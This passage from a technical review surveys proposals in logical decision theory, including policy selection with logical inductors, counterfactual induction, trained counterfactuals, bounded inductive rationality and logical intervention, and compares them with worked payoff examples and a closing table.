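An agent could also let an early stage of its logical inductor make the decision. If that stage chose the action directly, the agent would not use anything it had learned since. Suppose a perfect predictor offers the $1 and $10 boxes, and there is a $20 bonus for taking both boxes when a certain digit of pi is even. An early stage that gives "even" a probability of ½ values taking one box at $10 and taking both at $1 + ½ × $20 = $11. It would take both every day and earn $11 on average. Taking both only when the digit is even would earn an average of ½ × $21 + ½ × $10 = $15.50.

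*Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy* identifies this difficulty and tries to combine the early stage's ignorance of the agent's action with the later stage's knowledge of other facts. The method extracts from the later beliefs only information that is independent of the action, much as a statistician publishes averages that don't reveal anyone's individual answers. The author later reported major flaws, including that the method works only if someone carefully chooses which information to extract.

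Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* instead has the early stage choose a program. To act on day n, the agent first runs its market to a much earlier day m = f(n), such as the logarithm of n. It uses those prices to choose a policy p, which is a program that takes the later prices P_n as input and returns an action. Then it runs p. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

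E_m[U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p].

The x is there because the early market may not yet trade in sentences that mention a number as large as n. If f(n) is the base-2 logarithm, rounded down, the market on day 20 is used for every day from 1,048,576 to 2,097,151. It therefore estimates how well a policy would do on some unspecified day in that range, and the policy can look up which day it is.

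This is still the conditional rule, and the early market can still become too confident about which policy the agent will select. Demski therefore has the agent explore by sometimes selecting a policy in a way the early market can't foresee. The agent must also add new policies to its list slowly, or it would keep picking whichever policy the market overrated most. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can profit by betting against all the policies with the highest estimates, which corrects the overestimates.

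The method does well when a predictor is weaker than the agent's later beliefs but stronger than the stage that selects the policy. Suppose the agent has prices for day 1,000,000, the predictor has prices for day 1,000, and the agent selects its policy on day 20. The predictor can rerun the selection and see which policy was selected, even if the agent was exploring. The agent therefore learns that the $10 box is full when its policy is to take one box, and unlike LIEDT it takes one box. In XOR blackmail, the agent selects its policy before any letter arrives, and it refuses to pay because refusing leaves the chance of disaster at 1%.

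In another of Demski's examples, a creator gives an agent arbitrary goals but runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. It plants them if it selects its policy before it knows that it exists. If the market starts with sense data or axioms about the agent, it may infer the agent's existence too early, and the agent then has no reason to plant them.

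Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives little insight and no guidance on choosing f. It also appears to fail in Troll Bridge.

### How early is early enough

The agent needs to select its policy after the market's prices, which are nearly meaningless at first, have become informative but before they reveal the digit. There may be no such time. Suppose the prices reveal the digit by day 500 but don't reflect how Omega treats different policies until day 800. An agent that waits long enough to predict Omega will then also know the digit. A slower-growing f keeps the agent ignorant of more digits, but it also delays the point at which its policies become sensible.

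Readers of Demski's post proposed ways around this. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for problems like Omega's at the very beginning and decide immediately what to do. Demski replied that the earliest beliefs aren't good enough to recognise such problems. Richard Ngo suggested letting an even earlier stage decide how to use the early stage. Martín Soto, who had tried something similar with Demski, answered that extra stages give more protection against learning too much but also give more power to a very early stage that may choose badly. He argued that no general solution exists, because it would require knowing in advance which information the agent should use. Demski suggested relying on human intuitions about what an agent should ignore.

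The choice is harder when other agents are updateless too. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. An agent that commits early to driving straight can force its opponent to swerve, if the opponent reacts to its policy. But if both try to commit first, each has a reason to decide sooner and with less thought. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The agents also have less time to choose a whole policy, which is harder than choosing one action. Demski still thought agents should be updateless about ordinary facts, but he no longer thought they should be updateless about logical ones, although he was uncomfortable with treating the two so differently.

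Cole Wyeth objects in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that an agent bound by its early logical beliefs might follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. "I just would not build a robot that way," he writes. After a week of conversations with updateless decision theorists, he found no agreement about how far back an agent should go when choosing which beliefs to act on.

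Wyeth proposes that an agent should make commitments using everything it currently knows. In the hidden-bit problem, such an agent can commit to the best policy if it thinks to do so before it sees b. It would not pay Omega over a digit it had already calculated unless it had committed to paying beforehand. Wyeth concedes that an agent that can rewrite itself might do so when it is first switched on and knows almost nothing, which would bring back the problem of poor early beliefs. He hopes that the agent would need to do a lot of mathematics before it saw any reason to rewrite itself.

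### Early beliefs that can answer new questions

Part of the difficulty is that a logical inductor prices only finitely many sentences on any day, and a later agent may need the early price of a sentence that wasn't among them. In *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, Diffractor proposes representing early beliefs as a program that can compute an answer to any question on demand.

The standard market can't do this, because traders may respond to the price of any sentence, so finding one price could require finding infinitely many others. Diffractor imagines a hotel with infinitely many floors, where each sentence has a room on the floor that matches its length. A trader betting on floor 12 may look only at prices on floors 1 to 12, from that day or earlier, so finding any price takes a finite calculation. Traders carry their money upstairs and can spend on each floor only what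 they brought with them or left there the day before, which lets them bet on sentences of every length without overspending.

The agent may spend time proportional to the length of the question forming its early beliefs. Asking about the trillionth digit of pi takes only a few more symbols than asking about the third. The agent therefore has time to find that the third digit is 4, and keeps its money if Omega asks about that one, but it doesn't have nearly enough time to calculate the trillionth, so it pays. If Omega instead spent months describing the same position as "1 + 1 + 1 + …", the agent would have time to calculate the digit while forming its early beliefs, and would refuse to pay.

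Diffractor thinks refusing is reasonable in that case, since the agent spends no more time on the answer than Omega spends on the question. However, the proposal is incomplete. It explains how to extend early beliefs to new sentences, but Diffractor ran into many technical obstacles when trying to make an updateless agent behave sensibly with those beliefs.

### Updating unless there is a reason not to

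Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, suggest that an updateless agent could cope with a terrible prior by acting as though it had updated whenever that was to its advantage. They illustrate this with a version of Omega's game in which the coin is biased and every degree of bias is equally likely. Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. On the real toss, it asks the agent for $10 if the coin lands heads, and if the coin lands tails it pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid on heads.

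If all 20 practice tosses land heads, the probability of another head is 21/22. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing these 20 heads, the expected value of paying is 100 × 1/22 − 10 × 21/22 = −$5, so the agent should refuse. If Omega considers what the agent would do after every possible set of practice tosses, the agent should pay no matter how the tosses landed. The same updateless rule gives both answers, so the agent uses the practice tosses as evidence exactly when Omega does.

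The reason is that the value of a policy π breaks up into a sum over the possible observations o:

E[U | π] = Σ P(o | π) · E[U | π and o].

If a choice after one observation has almost no effect on the payoffs after other observations or on how likely each observation is, the agent can choose as though it had updated. In the hidden-bit problem, the choice when b = 1 affects only the earnings when b = 1, so the agent takes the $10. The choice when b = 0 also determines whether there is a $100 bonus when b = 1, so the agent chooses differently than it would if it had updated.

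To apply this to logic, one must say what counts as an observation when an agent merely thinks for longer. Demski and colleagues use the agent's entire list of beliefs. But a sentence that states all of tomorrow's prices is far longer than any sentence the market prices today. Eisenstat, in unpublished work they describe, gives these long sentences probabilities of their own, chosen so that

P_today(φ) = Σ P_today("tomorrow's prices are Q") · Q(φ), summed over the possible price lists Q.

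For example, if tomorrow's price for "the digit is even" is equally likely to be 90 cents or 10 cents, today's price must be 50 cents. Each day's change in prices then counts as an ordinary Bayesian update on the new list, which gives the agent something like a prior to return to. However, the equation also holds for a market that assigns probability 1 to its prices never changing. Any real change would then have had probability 0, so the construction needs further constraints.

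The agent also needs sensible early expectations about what would follow if its program returned a given action in a given state of belief. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more coherence rules would provide them. For example, an agent confident that something holds for every number should be confident that it holds for each particular number, no matter how long the sentence naming that number is. They have not proved this, and they think an earlier version, from Soto and Demski in 2023, is not very good.

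Demski's later essay *Coherent Care* treats the need for a prior as a drawback of updateless theories, and leaves open which mathematical truths the prior should include. It also allows for agents that update on some facts and not others. An agent may care only about the real world, and not about one where the trillionth digit of pi is different. Such an agent can reasonably refuse to give Omega $10. On this view, how much logic an agent should know before it conditions depends partly on what it cares about, though Demski has not fully worked out the idea.

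## Methods that replace the conditional expectation

Going back to an earlier stage of belief makes "A() = 10" more probable, but the agent still has to divide by that probability. Several researchers have looked for ways to value an action without this division. Their proposals differ mainly in what, if anything, corrects a wrong value for an action the agent never takes.

### A different action means a different program

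Jessica Taylor once held the nonrealist view of counterfactuals but later came to prefer an account she calls policy-dependent source code. Suppose a robot reads that its program is A, takes the $5, and afterwards asks what would have happened if it had taken the $10. Taylor thinks it would have been running some other program, B, and would not have read that its program was A, because one program cannot produce two policies. That world contains no contradiction, so on her account the question does not require a world in which A returns something that A does not return. In Kocurek's terms, "my algorithm" here means whichever program the robot runs.

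If the robot's program had been B, the past would also have been different, because its programmers would have written B and something would have led them to do so. Taylor accepts this, although it means giving up the usual assumption that an agent's later choices make no difference to what it saw earlier. She concedes that this makes decision problems harder to analyse.

In return, the agent avoids spurious proofs. The proof that the $10 note is worthless relies on the text of A(), which contradicts the supposition that the agent takes the $10. If the agent drops the text of A() when it makes this supposition, it has no contradiction to reason from. Taylor concludes that the agent does not need the chicken rule.

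However, the account does not specify which program B is. A commenter suggested a program exactly like A except that it takes the $10 in this one situation, and Taylor agreed that this was one way to fill in the theory. Another reader pointed out that if something caused the agent's program, that cause would have to be different too. Special cases like this are also risky at the troll's bridge, because a troll could punish any program that contains one.

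Demski raised a more serious objection. Suppose the agent has faced the two notes every day and has learned to take the $10. To value the $5 note, it must imagine a world in which its program takes the $5 in spite of all that experience. Such worlds may be unlike ours in other ways. If the $5 note turns out to be worth $100 in a tenth of them, taking it has a value of

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = $14.50,

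so the agent takes the note, and gets $5.

More experience may not help. For example, the agent might be very well off in the world where it runs a program with a built-in exception: "after ten days, take the $5 whenever you have taken it on at most a tenth of days so far". Each time the share of days on which it has taken the $5 falls to a tenth, the agent can stay consistent with that world only by taking the $5, so it does. It then takes the $10 until the share falls to a tenth again. The share never gets much below a tenth, which costs the agent about 50 cents a day. Demski admitted that he was guessing at how such an agent would reason.

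Taylor replied that any theory has to explain how an agent that wants the better note could have taken the worse one. The worse note may in fact maximise the agent's utility, the agent may want something else, or it may not maximise anything. Keeping the program fixed leaves only the first explanation, which she finds the strangest. She granted that worlds with odd programs might be odd in troublesome ways, and compared the situation to the smoking lesion, since each odd choice is evidence about the process that built the agent. Demski found the account more plausible after this but still expected it to fail in the way he had described. His doubt seems right, because the most plausible world where the agent takes the worse note may still be one where the notes have different payoffs, and the agent needs to know what the actual notes are worth.

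### Pricing sentences inside a contradiction

Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, keeps the contradiction and looks at how soon it appears. Appel avoided conditional probabilities partly because traders can easily distort ratios of tiny prices, and partly because people don't seem to divide one probability by another when they consider what would follow from something. For example, a person asked how a shortage of Estonian lumber would affect the price of pencils imagines the shortage and then thinks about pencils.

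The method is called counterfactual induction. Let S be a finite set of assumptions, such as the axioms of arithmetic, the texts of both programs and "A() = 10". If the agent in fact takes the $5, S is contradictory and implies everything, but it takes longer to refute in some ways than in others. Appel limits the value of a sentence φ under S to at most

V_S(φ) ≤ (length of the shortest disproof of S and φ) / (length of the shortest disproof of S).

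Suppose refuting S takes 10,000 steps, because it requires running A() to find that it returns 5. Adding "U() is not 10" to S produces a contradiction in only 50 steps, because U() is written to pay 10 to an agent that takes the $10. "U() is not 10" therefore has a value of at most 50 / 10,000 = 0.005. The values of a sentence and its negation must add up to 1, so "U() = 10" has a value of at least 0.995.

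Appel therefore uses the ratio only as an upper limit on the value. If the ratio were the value itself, φ and "not φ" would both get the value 1 whenever φ has nothing to do with the contradiction in S, because neither would shorten the disproof. Besides the rule about negations, Appel requires that S have the value 1 under S, that sentences equivalent by the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" have the same value, and that the value of "φ or ψ" never exceed the sum of the values of φ and ψ. *Counterfactual Induction (Lemma 4)* shows that the values can also respect implication, so that no sentence has a higher value than one it implies.

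These values need not be probabilities. Suppose exactly one of four things must happen, and every group of one, two or three of them has the value ½. The rules above allow this. But the probabilities of the four groups of three always add up to 3, while these values add up to 2. If the market posted these values as probabilities, a trader could bet on all four groups, at 50¢ for each $1 payout, and gain $1 for certain.

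In *Counterfactual Induction (Algorithm Sketch, Fixpoint Proof)*, a bet against φ under S pays

P_S(φ) − V_S(φ),

where P_S(φ) is the market price. This bet pays out even if S is false, whereas a conditional bet would be called off. Garrabrant's dominant trader could therefore no longer avoid paying. Under this formula, a trader that bets against "U() = 10" at 2 cents loses at least 97.5 cents on every share, even if the agent never takes the note. Proofs settle the bets, so the agent doesn't need to explore.

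Relying on proofs also has limits. If working out what the note pays takes as long as running A(), the ratio is close to 1 and hardly constrains the price. Eisenstat's bridge example is worse for the method, because the spurious proof that crossing ends badly is much shorter than any proof that the agent stays off the bridge. The ratio for a safe crossing is then close to 0, so the method reaches the same spurious conclusion. Appel was also "pretty sure" that suitable values always exist when S has no contradictions that follow from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" alone, but had trouble proving that the rule about "or" is compatible with the others.

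### Training traders on the actions taken

Spohn preferred a model with a separate probability distribution for each act, which leaves open where the distributions come from. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, lets a market learn them. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) The traders receive a possible action as an input, and the market produces one list of prices for each action. On day n, the agent takes the action a with the highest value of

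Σ P_n[a](σ) · U_n(σ), summed over all strings σ of n bits,

where each string is one way the relevant facts might turn out. A day goes as follows.

1. The agent recomputes what it did on every earlier day, and keeps the prices that the market gave under that day's actual action.
2. It gives each trader one of today's possible actions and collects the trader's bets, then does the same for the other actions.
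3. The market maker turns each set of bets into a list of prices.
4. The agent compares the actions by these prices and takes the best one.
5. From the next day on, the traders' budgets depend only on the bets they made when given the action the agent actually took.

The agent never divides by the probability of an action, but the guarantees of a logical inductor apply only to its prices for the actions it takes. If the agent always takes the $5, a trader that forecasts $5 when given "take the $5" and $0 when given "take the $10" has a perfect record. Benson-Tilsen writes that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals" and offers it as a baseline.

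The scheme has the modest advantage that the same trader has to value every action, so a trader that became rich by reading the text of U() will also value the $10 note correctly. But a trader that reads U() only when evaluating the $5 has an equally good record, and the scheme does not rank one above the other. The agent could tell them apart by occasionally taking the $10, with the usual drawbacks of exploration.

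### Testing promises instead of forecasting

Another way to avoid bad forecasts about untaken actions is to make no such forecasts. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, define a reward only for the option the agent takes. In each round, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent counts as rational if it meets two requirements:

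- Over many rounds, its average estimate must not stay above its average reward.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. In those tests, the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose payoffs are divided by 10, and the agent always takes the $5 note and estimates a reward of 0.5. One hypothesis recommends the $10 note and promises a reward of 1. The agent has to test this hypothesis, and each test earns exactly 1, so the rewards never fall short of the promise. The agent may therefore estimate less than 1 on only finitely many days. After that, its rewards must also average 1, so it must take the $10 note on nearly every day.

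Unlike Garrabrant's dominant trader, a pessimistic hypothesis, which promises no reward for taking the $10 note, cannot prevent this. It does not change the other hypothesis's promise, and the agent has no reason to follow it.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis starts with no money and receives a small allowance each round. For example, the ith hypothesis might get 1 / (n · i²) in round n. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the agent's action and collects the reward. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so it can always afford another test eventually, but the combined allowance that all hypotheses receive per round shrinks towards zero.

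The wait can be very long. Suppose the first hypothesis recommends the $5 and promises 0.5, and the only other hypothesis that matters recommends the $10 and promises 1. The second hypothesis needs more than 0.5 to win an auction. It first wins on day 52 if it is third on the list, but only after about 150,000 days if it is fifth. It then collects 1 for a bid of just over 0.5, so it can bid its full promise and wins every day from then on.

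The theory also handles a problem that defeats a logically omniscient agent. One option pays ½, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. The omniscient agent would always find that the option it was about to reject was better. The learning agent gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, so it settles on the first. It never considers what the second option would have paid. By the same reasoning, the agent learns to take only the $10 box when the predictor is always right, since it receives the full $10 every time it follows a hypothesis that recommends this and promises that amount.

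The tests replace random exploration, which Oesterheld and colleagues do not think rationality should require, since an agent might lack any source of randomness that its environment can't predict. They also object to regret, a common measure in bandit problems that compares the agent's reward with the reward from the best single option. In one version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes one box with probability p. Taking one box pays ¼ + p/2, and taking both pays p/4 more. The agent's regret is therefore p²/4, which it minimises by always taking both boxes. It then earns 0.25, whereas always taking one box would earn it 0.75 with a regret of 0.25.

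Two agents of this kind can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each cares only about the current round. With the payoffs used earlier, either player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the pair can come as close as one likes to any pattern of play that gives both players more than 1 on average, including constant cooperation. The result shows only that this can happen. In their proof, whenever one agent tests a hypothesis that recommends defecting, the other defects in the same round, so the agent running the test gets 1. If the opponent couldn't foresee the tests, like the imitator that LIEDT faced, it would keep cooperating and the agent would get 3 from each test.

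The agent needs slightly more computing power than any hypothesis it considers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's next action, recommend a different one, promise a reward of 1, and never be tested. The agent also learns only to maximise each round's reward. Testing is unsafe too, because the agent must eventually try a fatal action if a hypothesis keeps recommending it and promising a high reward.

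### Intervening on logical facts

*Operationalizing FDT*, which Vivek Hebbar published on 13 March 2026, assigns a value to untaken actions by adapting the causal rule to logical facts. To evaluate an action, the agent forgets every observation that depends on its action, cuts the links between the action and its logical causes, and then conditions on the action. Soares and Fallenstein had examined a similar approach, but Hebbar says more about how to build the graph of dependencies between logical facts.

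Hebbar's main example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A reliable predictor finds a traveller stranded in the desert and takes her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him once there. The rescue is worth 1,000 to her and paying costs her 1. She is now in town and has to decide whether to pay.

| | Pay | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on all she knows | 999 | 1,000 |
| Logical intervention | 999 | 0 |

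When she conditions, she already knows that she is in town, so paying only costs her money. But a predictor who foresees this reasoning leaves her in the desert. Under the logical intervention, her being in town depends on what her program returns, so she no longer takes it as given. She then expects to be stranded if she refuses, so she pays. An agent that conditions could also do well here if it had bound itself beforehand to pay or had chosen its policy early enough.

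The forgetting alone changes the decision, since a version that forgets without cutting any links also pays the driver. The two versions act differently in a logical form of XOR blackmail, in which the agent finds a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money has no influence on whether it dies. The version that cuts the links keeps the $10, and the other version burns it. Hebbar has no firm view on which is right, and suspects that an agent might never learn such a thing.

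The intervention changes all copies of a program at once, unlike the ordinary causal rule. Suppose three copies of a deterministic agent can each press a button. Each press costs the agent $1, and the agent receives $1,000 if at least two copies press. An agent that follows the causal rule and expects the other two not to press sees only a $1 loss from pressing. The logical intervention and conditioning both make all three press, for a gain of $997.

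The hard part is choosing the graph. Hebbar would start with an intuitive guess and check it against the agent's beliefs. A graph implies that some facts are independent of others, so the designer revises it if those facts are dependent under the agent's probabilities. This check fails for facts the agent already knows, because anything with a probability of 1 is independent of everything else. The agent would have to return to earlier beliefs, perhaps those from an early stage of a logical inductor. Alternatively, it could compare proofs and count two facts as related if their shortest proofs share structure. One commenter asked how this could represent facts that make each other less likely, and was told that a proof of one fact can never make another harder to prove.

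Independence also doesn't determine the direction of the arrows. In the guessed-coin example, any one of the three facts could be the effect of the other two. Hebbar acknowledges that several graphs can fit the same probabilities. Hebbar expects real graphs to contain enough other facts to rule out the wrong ones, but nobody has shown this for logical facts.

The method has further drawbacks. An agent that uses it does not pay Omega over a digit of pi that the agent has already calculated, unless the designer adds some logical updatelessness. The agent must also never update on its observations, a restriction Hebbar calls "very unfortunate", because otherwise it will count its copies twice. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, for example, a thirder who wakes up already considers tails twice as likely as heads. If she also treats her choice as deciding the bet at both awakenings that follow tails,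 she bets on tails at odds of 4 to 1.

The table sets the five methods side by side.

| Method | How it treats untaken actions | Need for exploration | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-dependent source code | Imagines a world where the agent runs another program | Only to learn how the world works | Unlikely but attractive worlds may lure the agent |
| Counterfactual induction | Prices outcomes by how soon they contradict the supposition | None | A short Löbian proof can make a good outcome look bad |
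| Trained counterfactuals | Makes a forecast for each action, but scores only the one taken | Needed to correct the other forecasts | Spurious counterfactuals |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Gives them no value | Tests any hypothesis that keeps promising more | Learning can be extremely slow, and tests can be fatal |
| Logical intervention | Sets the program's output in a graph of logical facts | None built in | No general method for drawing the graph |
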